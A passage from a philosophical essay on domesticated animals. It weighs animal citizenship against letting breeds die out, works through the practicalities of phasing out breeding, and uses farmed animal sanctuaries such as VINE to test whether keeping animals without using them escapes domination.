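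In *Political Animals*, Donaldson and Kymlicka make a new proposal for domesticated animals, a local politics they call the agora, after the public square of ancient Greek cities. People and animals who know each other would work out shared rules by trying things and seeing how everyone responded. Donaldson and Kymlicka think some farmed animal sanctuaries already do this. The animals could also leave. In *Scale Political* (2026), they describe the animals as members of a shared society "unless and until they choose to exit". They concede that few could safely leave soon, since there is little unsettled land and most domesticated animals no longer know how to live without people.

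The political theorist Rainer Bauböck accepts that people and animals might share power in a small community. But he explains in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?* that national parliaments would still decide how much power those communities had. A human villager can vote in both local and national elections, so she is an equal citizen at both levels. A hen might influence where the pond goes on her farm, but she has no part in making the law that says whether farmers may kill hens. In GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals* forum, the philosopher Paola Cavalieri argues that the conditions for even local power-sharing do not exist while factory farming continues on its present scale, and she would rather support animals' resistance. Bauböck replies that people have so much power over animals that only democratic majorities can change how animals live.

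Those majorities would consist of humans, who would have to give up meat and much else. Cochrane points out that women, workers and other excluded groups fought for their own inclusion, and that animals can resist what people do to them but cannot demand membership. He still thinks animals could gain membership, because children and severely disabled people have also relied on others to campaign for them, and most of us now accept them as full members.

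The precedent is encouraging, but voters have reasons to protect children and disabled people that don't apply to hens. Every voter was once a child, and any voter could become disabled or have a disabled child, but no voter will become a hen. If a parliament made hens citizens and later revoked their citizenship, the hens could not vote it out, and many would probably not know about the change until someone came to collect them. Donaldson and Kymlicka admit that animal citizenship depends on human goodwill. They think people can learn to use their power responsibly and share some of it, whereas Healey and Pepper deny that membership can make such power legitimate.

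## Would it be wrong to let domesticated breeds die out?

If people stopped breeding domesticated animals, as Francione asks, there would eventually be no spaniels, dairy cows or hens. Even many people who hate factory farming think this would be a terrible loss. They may think that a breed or species has value of its own, that future animals would miss out on good lives, or that people would wrong the animals now alive by preventing them from breeding. One of these complaints can be sound when the others are not. For example, if a virus made every hen infertile, hens would die out in a few years even though nobody had stopped them from breeding.

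### Whether breeds matter in themselves

Breeds are already dying out under ordinary farming. FAO's *Status and Trends of Animal Genetic Resources* (2024) lists 8,811 breeds of livestock and poultry, of which 666 are extinct, 2,323 are at risk and 1,259 are not at risk. FAO has no recent population figures for the other 4,563, slightly more than half. FAO's *Indicator 2.5.2* reports that 63% of local breeds (those reported by only one country) with a known status were at risk in 2025.

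Abolitionists have had very little to do with the decline of domesticated breeds. In Europe, North America and the Southwest Pacific, a few highly specialised breeds dominate farming, and most breeds of known status are at risk. According to RFD News' *Livestock Conservancy’s 2026 List Shows Progress for At-Risk Breeds*, the Livestock Conservancy, an American charity, works to save more than 180 breeds, focusing on those that fell out of favour in mainstream agriculture. One of its methods is to encourage people to eat them. Chang and Corman, in *Colonialism, Domestication, & Extinction*, quote one of its staff as saying "You need to eat them to save them – just don't eat them all."

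This slogan makes sense only if the breed matters more than the animals in it. American ranchers revived the Red Wattle pig for its juicy meat, but a Red Wattle on its way to slaughter gains nothing from there being more Red Wattles next year. Under the larder argument, the pig himself was at least supposed to be better off.

On Regan's theory, a breed cannot have a right to survive, because only individuals have rights. A breed has no memories, desires or welfare of its own, and a pig does not acquire stronger rights by being one of the last of his kind. The Swiss political theorist Bertrand Cassegrain takes the same view in *Ma fille et mon chat* (2014), where he defends letting pets reproduce but refuses to rely on any duty to species. He thinks that whether people may let domesticated animals continue depends on how the individual animals fare.

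Things without rights can still be worth keeping, as old churches are. FAO's main reason for keeping breeds is their genetic diversity, which it argues in *Domestic Animal Diversity Information System (DAD-IS)* can increase production and help livestock adapt to climate change. This is a good reason for people who intend to keep farming livestock, but a country that had given up livestock would have no use for a heat-tolerant cow. Preserving genes also doesn't require living animals. Seven of the extinct breeds survive as frozen material, from which breeders might one day recreate them, and if only genes mattered, we could preserve the other breeds the same way.

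Most people who love a breed would find frozen genetic material a poor substitute for it, which suggests that they value something else, such as a way of life with Shetland ponies or the look of a hillside with sheep on it. This cultural value is real, and it resembles the value of a language. Something irreplaceable is lost when the last speakers of a language die, so we may record the language, teach it and pay for schools, but we may not make anyone have children to keep it going. Similarly, a breed's cultural value may be a reason to continue it if breeding wrongs no one, but it could hardly justify breeding dogs that struggle to breathe.

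In his 2007 essay on the Abolitionist Approach website, Francione says that domestication would not be acceptable even if biological diversity depended on it. He also denies that diversity does depend on it, because domesticated animals are the products of selective breeding. Where they have wild relatives, he would protect those first, for their own sake. This works better for chickens, whose wild relatives still live in Asian forests, than for cattle, whose wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in the seventeenth century. But he is probably right about diversity overall. Chang and Corman cite a United Nations estimate that agriculture threatens 24,000 of the 28,000 species at risk of extinction, so a world with far fewer cattle would probably have more kinds of wild animals.

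Chang and Corman are nevertheless uneasy about this way of talking. Environmentalists often list farm animals alongside plastic and greenhouse gases as out-of-control waste. Chang and Corman accept that Francione and others who favour extinction act out of compassion, and they too want industrial breeding to end. But they fear that people who get used to thinking of cows as surplus will find it easier to cull them. That is a good reason to watch how people treat the last cows during a phase-out, but it doesn't show that there must always be cows.

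### Lives that would never begin

The philosopher Richard Chappell worries less about losing breeds than about the good lives that would never be lived. In *Don't Void Your Pets*, Chappell (2025) accuses Francione and Charlton of a "philosophical pathology", the habit of dwelling on moral wrongs and forgetting that good lives are good. He also criticizes Richard Healey, who argued in an essay for LSE that people hold illegitimate power over their pets. Healey mentions dogs on leads and dogs tied to lampposts, and Chappell asks whether a few minutes at a lamppost could make a dog's life not worth living.

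Chappell argues that life as a pet is clearly good overall, and that it is the best life realistically available to many animals. If both claims are true, he thinks, they justify the power that owners have. He adds that a supposed right must be a mistake if respecting it would go against the animal's interests. For example, nobody thinks we have a right not to be exposed to oxygen without our consent.

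Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Chappell reposted the essay, disputed the claim that pets have good lives. Henry Stanley pointed to neutering, boredom, confinement and inherited illness, and said he would probably rather not exist than be a pet. He thought that rabbits, which many owners leave alone in outdoor hutches, probably have bad lives overall, and that cats and dogs do better. Another reader, JoA, objected that nobody can create only happy pets, because the trade that supplies pets to loving homes also includes puppy mills and produces strays.

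Chappell replied that he was attacking a different view, that pets should not exist even if their lives are good. This is fair, since Francione says he would let dogs die out even if every dog had a loving home. But it makes Chappell's conclusion much narrower. If JoA is right about the trade, someone could agree with everything Chappell says about happy pets and still want to close most breeding businesses.

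Chappell's second premise also seems to compare the wrong things. He says he would much rather be reincarnated as a well-kept pet than as a starving stray, and so would almost anyone. But someone deciding whether to breed a litter is choosing whether the puppies will exist at all, not whether they will have a home or live on the street. Chappell therefore needs the claim that a good life is a reason to create someone, which philosophers have disputed since Salt's time. Even if he is right, Healey can reply that a good life does not show that the power over it is legitimate, since a happy child can still have a complaint about how her parents treat her.

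Another reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether Chappell would also support farming animals that had good enough lives. Chappell said he would in principle, though accepting such farms might make people take animals less seriously. He added that by the same logic there is no intrinsic objection to humanely farming extra humans for their organs, although it is good that the idea appals us. His position is consistent, but many readers will see the conclusion about humans as a reason to doubt the theory.

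Concern for lost lives is not a reason to preserve any particular breed, either. If a thousand happy mongrels replaced the last thousand happy spaniels, spaniels would be extinct, but no good lives would be lost.

Cassegrain avoids these problems by admitting that the loss would be ours. An animal who is never born has no interests, so she loses nothing, but people would lose a kind of relationship that enriches their lives. He accepts that wanting to keep it is selfish, but points out that people often have children for the same selfish reason and nobody blames them. If parents may have a daughter partly because they want family life, a household may let its cat have kittens because it wants to keep living with cats, provided that the kittens will live well. This seems to me the best of the arguments from loss, although it shows only that people may continue to live with cats, not that they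 must.

### Whether sterilisation wrongs the animals now alive

Donaldson and Kymlicka object to stopping all births on behalf of the animals that already exist, because it would mean interfering with the sex lives and families of every domesticated animal on earth. They argue in *Zoopolis* that animals have a right not to have their reproduction curtailed without good reason, and that abolitionists ignore this interest. People would be outraged if a government sterilised everyone to spare their descendants from injustice.

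Francione denies that animals have a right to reproduce, but even if they do, it could have limits. It is harder to say what an animal loses by not reproducing. A cow may want to mate, have company, and lick and feed a calf, but she probably has no wish to leave descendants. A vasectomised dog can still mate, and a spayed one may lose the desire to, though she has to go through surgery. An animal who never has young might miss a great deal or almost nothing, and we have no good way to find out which.

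The interference needed to prevent breeding also varies by species. A keeper can prevent chicks without surgery, by taking away the eggs or keeping hens without a cockerel. Most dairy cows get pregnant because a farmer has them inseminated, so ending their breeding mainly requires him to stop. Cats are the difficult case, because a cat who goes outdoors will usually find a mate unless she has been spayed.

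### Albersmeier's conditional extinctionism

The German philosopher Frauke Albersmeier accepts much of *Zoopolis*, including the idea that existing animals should be citizens, but thinks it may still be right to let the most dependent ones die out. Albersmeier's *In Defence of Extinctionism* (2014) separates extinctionism from abolitionism, which critics had used as two words for the same view. An abolitionist wants to end a practice, such as owning animals, while an extinctionist thinks people may or must prevent a group of animals from reproducing until none are left. One can therefore hold the first view without the second, as Donaldson and Kymlicka do.

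Chang and Corman summarise four reasons for Albersmeier's position. Domesticated animals would always be vulnerable to people, they would remain heavily dependent and have little autonomy, it would be hard to hold their carers to account, and they would become too numerous if people let them breed freely.

The point about accountability is the most original. A child who is beaten at home will usually learn to talk and may tell a teacher, but a dog can never tell anyone. To be sure that nobody was mistreating her, the state would have to watch her carers around the clock, which would destroy their privacy. Albersmeier considers fitting animals with a chip that reports stress or thirst to the authorities. The chip might reveal that a carer had forgotten to give the dog water, but not whether her life was going well. Even a devoted carer can misread what she wants.

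Donaldson and Kymlicka hope that animals will gain more control over their lives. Albersmeier replies that this creates a dilemma. If cows learned to live largely without people, they would be more like the squirrels and pigeons that *Zoopolis* calls denizens, and would no longer need the care that citizenship was designed to secure. If they stayed dependent, each new generation would face the same risks.

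Albersmeier's more modest conclusion is that people should prevent births for as long as they cannot protect the young. A couple in a refugee camp might decide, perhaps on friends' advice, not to have a baby until they know where they will end up. A cat cannot take such advice, so people have to decide for her. On this view, campaigners should work for citizenship for animals and for sterilisation at the same time, and the case for sterilisation would weaken as protection improved. This seems right for strays in a town where shelters kill healthy animals for lack of homes. A kitten born there has poor prospects, and preventing her birth also leaves more homes for the cats already waiting.

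Albersmeier goes further and claims that extinction would be the better choice for very dependent animals even in a society like the one *Zoopolis* describes. One argument is that mistakenly stopping the breeding would harm only the animals who wanted young, while mistakenly letting it continue may harm generation after generation.

But this argument counts the harm in future lives and leaves out the good. It would also apply to humans, since a mistaken decision to stop having children would frustrate only the people now alive, while a mistaken decision to continue could lead to centuries of misery. Albersmeier answers that dependence is a matter of degree, and that domesticated animals are much more dependent than most people. The argument then depends on how likely a well-protected animal is to have a bad life. For a dog with good carers and regular visits from an inspector, that risk seems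 too small to justify letting dogs die out.

### How a phase-out would run

Suppose a country stops all breeding and slaughter on the same day. It has a hundred hens, a hundred cattle and a hundred horses, with their ages spread evenly. Their natural lifespans are about 8 years for hens, 20 for cattle and 25 for horses.

| Years after breeding stops | Hens | Cattle | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
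| 4 | 50 | 80 | 84 |
| 8 | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 12 | 0 | 40 | 52 |
| 16 | 0 | 20 | 36 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice some animals would die early and a few horses would live past thirty. Farm animals would also survive longer on average than the table suggests. Farmers kill them young, so most of those alive today have nearly all their natural lives ahead of them. If the hundred hens were all a year old, most might still be alive six years later.

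The figures raise a problem for a conditional phase-out. Parliaments can easily take eight years to reform the law, and by then there would be no hens left to protect. Albersmeier accepts that a species might die out before people learned to protect it. But anyone who wants only a pause would have to keep a small flock breeding under the best care available, with a new generation hatching every few years.

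If each of the world's roughly 7.9 billion laying hens had seven years left, people would owe the survivors about 55 billion hen-years of food, shelter and treatment, with fewer eggs each year to help pay for it. No country could take this on overnight. If demand for eggs instead halved every ten years, farmers would be keeping about a billion hens after thirty years, and ending egg farming then would be far more manageable. But farmers would go on killing hens throughout those thirty years. Francione would want people to stop eating eggs at once, but since they won't all do so, the hens alive when egg farming ends would probably be the only ones to die of old age.

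The keeper is the first who owes these animals care, because he bred or bought them knowing that they would depend on someone. But a sixty-year-old farmer with a herd of calves cannot meet this duty alone, because the calves may outlive him. Governments sometimes make mining companies set money aside to clean up a site, and they could make farmers set money aside to feed their animals after the farm closes. Taxpayers should probably contribute too, since governments encouraged the industry and most of the public bought its products.

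The last animals would need company and veterinary care as well as food. Hens, cattle and horses live in groups, so as numbers fell, keepers would have to bring the survivors together, perhaps from hundreds of miles away. Someone would also have to train vets to care for old cows when few cows were left to practise on.

Some animals would escape the phase-out. Chang and Corman describe cows in north-western Italy that escaped slaughter and now live in the hills, coming down to the villages after dark. After Hurricane Floyd hit North Carolina in 1999, pigs swam out of flooded farms, joined feral herds and multiplied. To make dogs extinct, people would have to catch and sterilise the hundreds of millions that live outside direct human control. An abolitionist who objects to control has good reason to avoid that coercion and only close the breeding businesses.

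### Control of breeding under the alternatives

Defenders of a phase-out can reply to Donaldson and Kymlicka that people who live with these animals will control their breeding in any case. Farmers and pet breeders already do. Cassegrain points out that *Zoopolis* also accepts strict limits to prevent overpopulation and suggests that some females might raise one family and then have no more. He concludes that a right to reproduce with so many exceptions is too weak to justify continuing domestication.

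The arithmetic supports him. A population stays level if each female leaves two surviving young on average. If dogs have litters of six and all the puppies survive, only one female in three can ever be a mother, and she can have only one litter, even in a society that regards all dogs as citizens. Every mare, by contrast, could have two foals, since mares usually have one at a time. People could avoid choosing which animals breed by letting cats and dogs breed freely, but many of the young would then starve or die of disease.

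A female dog who never has puppies loses the same thing whether her community is limiting the number of dogs or phasing them out. Donaldson and Kymlicka can still say that the reasons differ. A limit leaves room for other dogs to have families and protects the puppies who are born, while a total ban on breeding prevents any dog from having a family. A ban also affects dogs who would never have bred, because they would grow old without any young dogs to play with.

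## Farmed animal sanctuaries as a test of keeping without use

If people stopped breeding farm animals, the last generation would need somewhere to grow old. A few thousand farm animals already live in sanctuaries. Farm Sanctuary started the movement at Watkins Glen, New York, in 1986 (Donaldson and Kymlicka, *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries*, 2015). By 2015 the United States had at least fifty sanctuaries with a public profile. They take in cows, pigs, sheep and poultry from farms, cruelty cases and overwhelmed hobby farmers. They mostly keep their animals for life, whereas dog rescues usually look for private homes for theirs. Most sanctuaries also run tours and campaigns to persuade people to give up meat, eggs and milk.

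A sanctuary is the closest real case to version B of our example, in which the keeper never kills or sells a hen, and it goes further because nobody there needs the hens' eggs. If using animals is the only thing wrong with keeping them, a good sanctuary should not wrong its animals. Any remaining objection must concern either the keepers' control or the bodies that earlier breeders gave the animals. Sanctuaries cannot test the whole of domestication, though, because almost none let their animals breed.

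### Refuge or community

Donaldson and Kymlicka visited six sanctuaries in Ontario, New York and Vermont. They distinguish two models, though real sanctuaries mix them. The usual model combines refuge with advocacy: staff heal and protect the animals and present them to visitors as "ambassadors" for the billions still on farms. The alternative is an intentional community, a group that lives together to try out a better way of living, with the animals as members who help shape it.

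| | Refuge with advocacy | Intentional community |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with people | Carers, managers and day visitors | Also people who come to live there |
| Grouping | Often by species, breed or sex | Animals choose their company unless the danger is unmanageable |
| Reproduction | None | Limited, with attention to which animals want sex or young |
| Land | Cleared, fenced pasture | Varied land, including woods, with more risk |
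| Work | None, because it looks like exploitation | Useful activities that the animal enjoys |
| Display | Tours are central | Animals are not there to be seen |

Donaldson and Kymlicka doubt that the tours achieve much. Few visitors have seen inside a factory farm, so they may mainly notice that a sanctuary with red barns and fenced fields looks like the farm in a children's book. When they wrote, nobody had studied whether visits change what people eat. One American poll found that only one in five vegans and vegetarians keeps to the diet, which suggests that even a moving visit may not change what people eat for long.

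The tours also raise a doubt about whether sanctuary animals are free from use. A pig whose life story brings in donations is doing a job, though an easy one. There is little to object to if he can walk away from visitors and the donations buy his straw. It would be worse if staff kept him in a small paddock so that people could see him. The same conflict can arise over which animals to admit. A sanctuary that wants to show the public the effects of intensive breeding will choose birds that can barely walk, while one that looks for animals likely to thrive on its land might choose hardier birds.

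Donaldson and Kymlicka's main criticism is that sanctuaries resemble what the sociologist Erving Goffman called total institutions, places such as asylums and orphanages where people live cut off from society under a routine that others run. Although the staff are often kind, the routine comes to suit them as well as the residents, the residents have few ways to contest it, and people who think of themselves as carers find it hard to see that they are also restricting someone. Refugees may put up with this for a time because they expect to leave, but sanctuary animals will never leave, so Donaldson and Kymlicka think a home for people with intellectual disabilities is a better comparison.

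Their model is Botton Village in North Yorkshire, where about 150 of the 280 residents have such disabilities. These residents live with host families, work on the farm or in the shops, and take part in village decisions. The other villagers are their neighbours and workmates, not paid carers. Researchers have found that quality of life there compares well with that in group homes and residential campuses. Botton is a helpful model for contact and work, but less so for decisions, because a resident who hates her job can usually tell someone, while a sheep depends on somebody noticing.

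Some sanctuaries have already loosened their control. The Pig Preserve in Tennessee keeps about a hundred pigs on a hundred acres and lets them form their own groups. It takes in "problem pigs" whom other sanctuaries had to keep apart, and reports that much of their aggression soon disappears. If so, crowding caused that aggression, rather than the pigs' temperament. The evidence comes from the Preserve itself, which also favours younger and healthier pigs, but an animal with room to avoid its rivals will plausibly fight less.

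More freedom also brings more danger. A cow may fall in the hills and lie there for hours before anyone finds her, and chickens who learn to roost in trees may refuse to come down to a safe coop. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept these risks within limits, since people also want more from life than safety. However, an adult who takes up climbing chooses the risk for herself. A hen can choose whether to go through an open gate to the woods, but only after her keeper has decided how much danger to allow.

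### Four days at VINE

The most detailed study of a less restrictive sanctuary is *Animal Agency in Community* (Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, 2020), which describes VINE (Veganism Is the Next Evolution), a sanctuary on about 100 acres of hilly land in Vermont. In April 2018, over 600 animals of some 18 species lived there, along with three people. Eight researchers spent four days at the sanctuary, where they mended fences, handed out food, talked to the staff, and took notes and photographs. They had no hypothesis to test, and afterwards sorted their observations into four themes: place, routine, social roles and social norms.

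The animals had a good deal of choice about where to spend their time. Two chickens who had recovered from illness refused to leave the infirmary, so it became their home. Some ducks took over a coop meant for roosters, and the geese, who disliked the big pond, bathed in a water trough. A sheep called Shadow lived with the alpacas instead of the other sheep. Many cows could move between the shared area around the barn and a large upper pasture, where a herd lived mostly apart from people. A cow who wanted to move stood at the gate until someone opened it. Some did this often and others never did.

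Staff set the routines, but the animals could change some of them. The birds disliked being caught in the open for their daily health check, so staff began checking them as they left the coop in the morning. An elderly cow called Autumn disliked the crush at breakfast, so she waited until the barn was empty and then came in for the grain that the sanctuary's coordinator had saved for her. After a long course of injections for pneumonia, one of the cattle, CoCo, would let two of the staff approach only if they showed their empty hands.

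These observations need little interpretation. A hen who could sleep almost anywhere but keeps returning to the infirmary presumably likes it there. The claims about social roles involve more guesswork. A large horned animal called Scotty spent much of the visit watching the researchers while the rest of the herd ignored them. Blattner and colleagues conclude that Scotty was acting as a guardian and that the others recognised this. But Scotty may just have been warier than the others, and four days is too short to tell. They had better evidence of teaching, or at least of learning. The researchers watched hens from a laboratory, who had drunk only from sipper bottles, learn from the resident birds to drink from a basin.

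The researchers were struck by how rarely the animals hurt each other. When a grocery chain's unsold produce arrived twice a week, hens ran under the excited cows without being trampled. Cattle stepped over birds, and those with horns didn't use them to drive others from the food. People enforced some of the norms, including a rule against running in the barn. The animals mainly tolerated other members of the community, and the chickens would tear apart any frog that wandered in.

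The staff also said that as the number of roosters grew, some of them from cockfighting, the place began to feel "like a prison yard" and bullies took over. They said the mood improved almost overnight after VINE took in 90 hens. The staff believe that the hens preferred gentler roosters, so roosters no longer gained from aggression. They may be right, but with many more hens the roosters also had less to compete over, and one such episode is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

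The study bears most directly on whether domesticated animals want to live with people. Their preferences seem to have varied. Several animals sought the researchers out for scratching, while the only pig ignored them or hid. Muscovy ducks could come and go as they pleased, and some chickens and ducks moved between the sanctuary and the wild. This counts against the idea that all domesticated animals crave human company, and against the idea that they would all leave if they could. But a duck who returns may do so for the food. Testing whether she also wants human company would require offering her the same food and shelter in a place without people.

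The evidence has other limits. The researchers chose to study one sanctuary because its animals had unusual freedom, and they had no comparison group. They sympathised with its aims, and two of them had given it money. Donaldson had co-written the theory of animal citizenship that the findings seem to support. Much of what they learned about the animals' histories came from staff. They call their analysis preliminary and somewhat speculative, which is fair. It shows that animals of many species can share a barn peacefully and influence how people run it, but not that they do better than animals in a sanctuary that separates species. To test that, observers with no stake in the result would need to count injuries, movements and approaches to people at several sanctuaries for about a year.

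Pablo Castelló, a political theorist who discusses this research on Knowing Animals' *Episode 236* (2025), stayed at VINE for eight weeks. According to *Sanctuaries as Refusal* (Weisberg 2025), Castelló's 2024 article argues that VINE captures part of what a democracy including animals would be like. Eight weeks is long enough to see whether an animal's habits last, but the evidence still comes from one sympathetic observer at the same unusual sanctuary. Other sanctuaries may have less room to experiment. *Unveiling Shared Histories* (Leth-Espensen 2024) studied two in rural Denmark and found that industrial farming had shaped even the legal standards of care they worked under.

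### What devoted keepers still impose

Miriam Jones, a co-founder of VINE, says sanctuaries subject animals to fences, enforced routines, forced sterilisation and force-feeding, and she calls the small choices left to them "fake freedoms". Donaldson and Kymlicka think that label goes too far, because micro agency is still real, but they agree that most sanctuaries offer no macro agency.

Some of the restrictions are easy to justify. A rooster at VINE called Baldy tries hard to stay out of the coop at night, but the staff shut him in because he doesn't know how to avoid predators. The staff usually steer weak animals towards gentler ground, but they let one frail cow live with the herd on the rough upper pasture because she kept showing that she wanted to. Both decisions seem reasonable, but in each case the staff decided whether the animal's wishes would prevail.

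Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest appointing an advocate for the animals, who would ask hard questions whenever someone restricts them in the name of safety or practicality. They would also bring in outside vets and experts on animal behaviour. VINE's staff instead like to make important decisions in the big barn, standing among the animals, so that nobody forgets whom they are talking about. This probably makes people more careful, but the animals still cannot stop a decision that goes against them.

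Sanctuaries control reproduction more strictly than almost any other part of their animals' lives. Nearly all prevent births, usually because each animal born there would take up space that could go to a rescued one. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that nobody would sterilise people in a refugee camp to make room for more refugees. The comparison is a good argument against operating on a healthy animal to save space, but a weaker one against taking away a hen's eggs.

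Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that animals can still care for young, and live among others of different ages, without having offspring of their own. Autumn, the elderly cow at VINE, had lost nine calves on a dairy farm, and after the researchers' visit she adopted a calf called Gemini. Hens often look after younger birds. Most of VINE's male animals arrive already castrated or partly castrated, and the staff sterilise others only as a last resort. If a bird hides her nest and seems able to raise her chicks safely, the staff make an exception and let her raise them.

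### Hens on birth control

A keeper who doesn't want eggs still has to deal with hens that keep laying them. Rosenfeld's *Witnessing Pandora* describes a hen found outside a petrol station one winter and taken to a sanctuary. Pandora came from stock bred to lay almost every day, which puts hens at high risk of cancer and other diseases. Rosenfeld volunteered at American sanctuaries and did more than sixty interviews with vets and people involved with sanctuaries. Over two years, one sanctuary in California had post-mortems done on most of its dead chickens, excluding those killed by predators, and most of the birds examined had died of reproductive problems.

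The founder of another sanctuary changed her hens' housing, diet and lighting (farmers use extra light to make hens lay more), but the birds kept dying. In the early 2010s her vet suggested deslorelin, a hormone implant first developed for ferrets, which shuts down the ovaries. Other sanctuaries heard about it from her. The implant makes a hen moult, so for a while she looks bedraggled and seems tired or depressed. Each implant costs $75 to several hundred dollars and lasts from a few weeks to many months. If an implant cost $150 and lasted six months, treating our twenty hens would cost $6,000 a year. Many sanctuaries therefore treat only some of their birds, or none.

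The implant gives the keeper more control over a hen's reproduction than most farmers have. But it keeps her alive, so it seems to be a treatment and not a wrong, like the contraceptives a vet might give a cow, even though the hen cannot agree to it. Pandora's case also shows that some of the damage lasts after the use ends, since her keepers cannot give her a body that lays only a dozen eggs a year. This is a strong reason not to breed more hens like her, even for a life in a sanctuary.

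Hens without implants keep laying, and sanctuaries commonly feed the eggs back to them, raw, scrambled or boiled, with the shells. This replaces some of the calcium the hens lose through laying, and they seem to love it. Roosters get some of the eggs too, and staff at Farm Sanctuary put eggs out for the foxes.

Other treatment is difficult because few vets know how to care for an old chicken. Farm vets learn to protect the flock, and often advise killing a sick bird. American rules also class chickens as food animals, which limits the drugs a vet may give even to a hen nobody will eat. Sanctuaries can make the opposite mistake and keep animals alive too long. One vet told Rosenfeld about a sanctuary that was especially reluctant to put animals down, even when they were suffering and beyond help. On the deprivation account, death is no loss to a hen who has only pain left. But sanctuary staff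 have some reason to distrust a vet's advice to kill a bird, after years of hearing vets recommend it for birds they could have treated.

### Meat for cats and disease among birds

Many farmed animal sanctuaries also take in cats, which are obligate carnivores and need nutrients found in meat. Weisberg accepts that even sanctuaries that campaign for veganism must compromise for such animals. A sanctuary that rescues hens and buys chicken for its cats pays for the slaughter of the same kind of animal it saves. Eggs the hens have abandoned can supply part of a cat's diet, and Donaldson and Kymlicka doubt that using them this way exploits anyone.

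Taking in a cat who already exists may add very little killing, because she would have eaten other animals wherever she lived. Breeding cats would add more, since each new generation would need feeding. Unless people can keep cats healthy without slaughter, this is a bigger problem for those who want a shared society with cats to continue than for a sanctuary that looks after a few strays.

Protecting sanctuary animals from disease can mean restricting their freedom. Sanctuaries that keep species apart often do so to stop infections spreading. At VINE, flocks of wild turkeys mix with the domesticated birds, which gives them company but may also bring in avian influenza. During an outbreak, a keeper might have to shut every bird indoors for weeks. Most of us accept quarantine for people, so confining the birds for a time need not wrong them. But when avian influenza reaches a farm, officials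 generally kill the whole flock, which nobody would do to the residents of a nursing home. Dangers outside the sanctuary also limit how freely the animals can roam. Blattner and colleagues point out that animals who leave VINE's land risk impoundment, quarantine or death.

### Politics, refusal or hospice

Because outside laws restrict sanctuaries so much, some writers think sanctuaries have to engage with the politics around them. Meijer (2021), in *Sanctuary Politics and the Borders of the Demos*, uses a thought experiment about Zatopia to argue that sanctuaries risk repeating violence if people think of them as separate from larger political structures. Meijer prefers "expanded sanctuary", which links refuge to those structures and gives a voice to the people or animals who seek it. Meijer's examples are VINE and We Are Here, a collective of migrants in the Netherlands. The migrants can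 state their own demands to the public, whereas VINE's animals can influence where they sleep and when they eat but depend on people to campaign for changes to the laws that govern them.

Weisberg thinks a sanctuary can be political even if nobody intends it to be. The argument draws on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's idea of a "Great Refusal", a protest against the existing order. In an economy where people value animals for what they yield, spending money and labour on animals who yield nothing is already a protest. Weisberg volunteered for three weeks at a sanctuary in Catalonia, where nobody expected anything of two pigs called Patricia and Javi. Patricia, who was disabled, had her own barn and pool, and Javi dug mud baths nearby.

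Weisberg is right that this is a remarkable way to treat a pig. But refusing to use animals does not mean giving up power over them. Patricia's keepers could have asked nothing of her and still decided everything about her day. Weisberg admits that sanctuaries fence, tag and sterilise their animals, and regards VINE as the better model. The idea of refusal explains what sanctuaries reject, but is little help in choosing between the two models for running one.

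Abolitionists can see a sanctuary as something like a hospice, which gives a last generation of domesticated animals a comfortable life and doesn't plan for another. Donaldson and Kymlicka report that many people who run sanctuaries hold this view in private, though few say so in their mission statements. In public, sanctuaries usually say they prevent births because they lack space. United Poultry Concerns, which Davis founded, says it doesn't let its hens hatch chicks because it is a sanctuary and not a breeding operation, and because it doesn't want to bring birds into a world that mistreats most of them and in which millions already need homes.

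The two views now lead to nearly the same practice, so a sanctuary without chicks is not evidence that its founders want chickens to die out. The views would lead to different practices if farms closed and no more animals arrived. Suppose a sanctuary had an empty barn, enough money, and a healthy hen sitting on fertile eggs. Someone who had prevented births only to save space would no longer have a reason to take the eggs. An abolitionist would still take them, and would need to explain what was wrong with letting the chicks live there.

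## Power over well-kept animals: non-domination and legitimacy, to 2026

One answer is that whoever lets the chicks hatch will have power over them for the rest of their lives. She may use it only to feed and protect them, but the chicks couldn't stop her from using it differently. Some philosophers think such power wrongs those who live under it, however gently the powerful behave. If these philosophers are right, version B of our example could be unjust even though the keeper never kills a hen and no hen ever suffers.

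### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). On his definition, one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests, even if she never interferes. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, illustrates this with a kind slave-owner who leaves his slave alone. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because her master could change his mind and she has only his good nature to protect her. She would count as free if freedom only meant that nobody interferes.

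Pettit doesn't object to all interference. A tax office interferes when it takes some of a worker's wages, but if the law fixes the amount and she can appeal, the office is not acting at will.

The keeper in version B is much like the kind master. She has never sold a hen, but she could sell all twenty this afternoon. Welfare law may forbid her to starve them, but it doesn't give them a right to stay.

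A slave usually knows that her master has power over her. She watches his moods and learns to flatter him, so his power affects her even when he doesn't use it. A hen, by contrast, doesn't know that her keeper could sell her. Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, asks why animals should care about a power that nobody exercises.

Domination may be objectionable even when the dominated person doesn't know about it, though. Suppose a man with advanced dementia has a guardian who could legally spend his savings on herself. He doesn't know this, and she never touches the money. Most of us would still want the law to forbid her from spending it, but this may be because some guardians are dishonest and we can't tell in advance which ones. If we were certain that this guardian would never take any money, it would be hard to say what the man would gain from a change in the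 law. When people don't know they are dominated, the main objection seems to be the risk that the power over them will be abused.

### Who could object on a hen's behalf

Pettit thinks public power avoids domination only if officials respond to people's interests and people can challenge what officials decide. In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen discuss whether animals could ever meet the second condition. The political theorist Marcel Wissenburg had argued in 2014 that they could not. A hen given rights cannot claim them, let alone dispute which rights she should have. Wissenburg concluded that human power over animals will always be domination, and at best a benevolent feudalism in which humans assign each animal a role and take responsibility for the harmony of the whole.

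One way to resist this is to drop the second condition. Frank Lovett and Christian List think it is enough if officials respond to everyone's interests and a neutral body enforces the rules. For our hens, this might be an inspector who fines the keeper if they have less space than the law requires. But another theorist, Blunt, objects that an idealised apartheid could pass this test. White officials could think carefully about the interests of black people, write unequal rules for them and enforce the rules impartially. Similarly, the inspector can punish a keeper who breaks the rules but cannot say that the rules are unfair.

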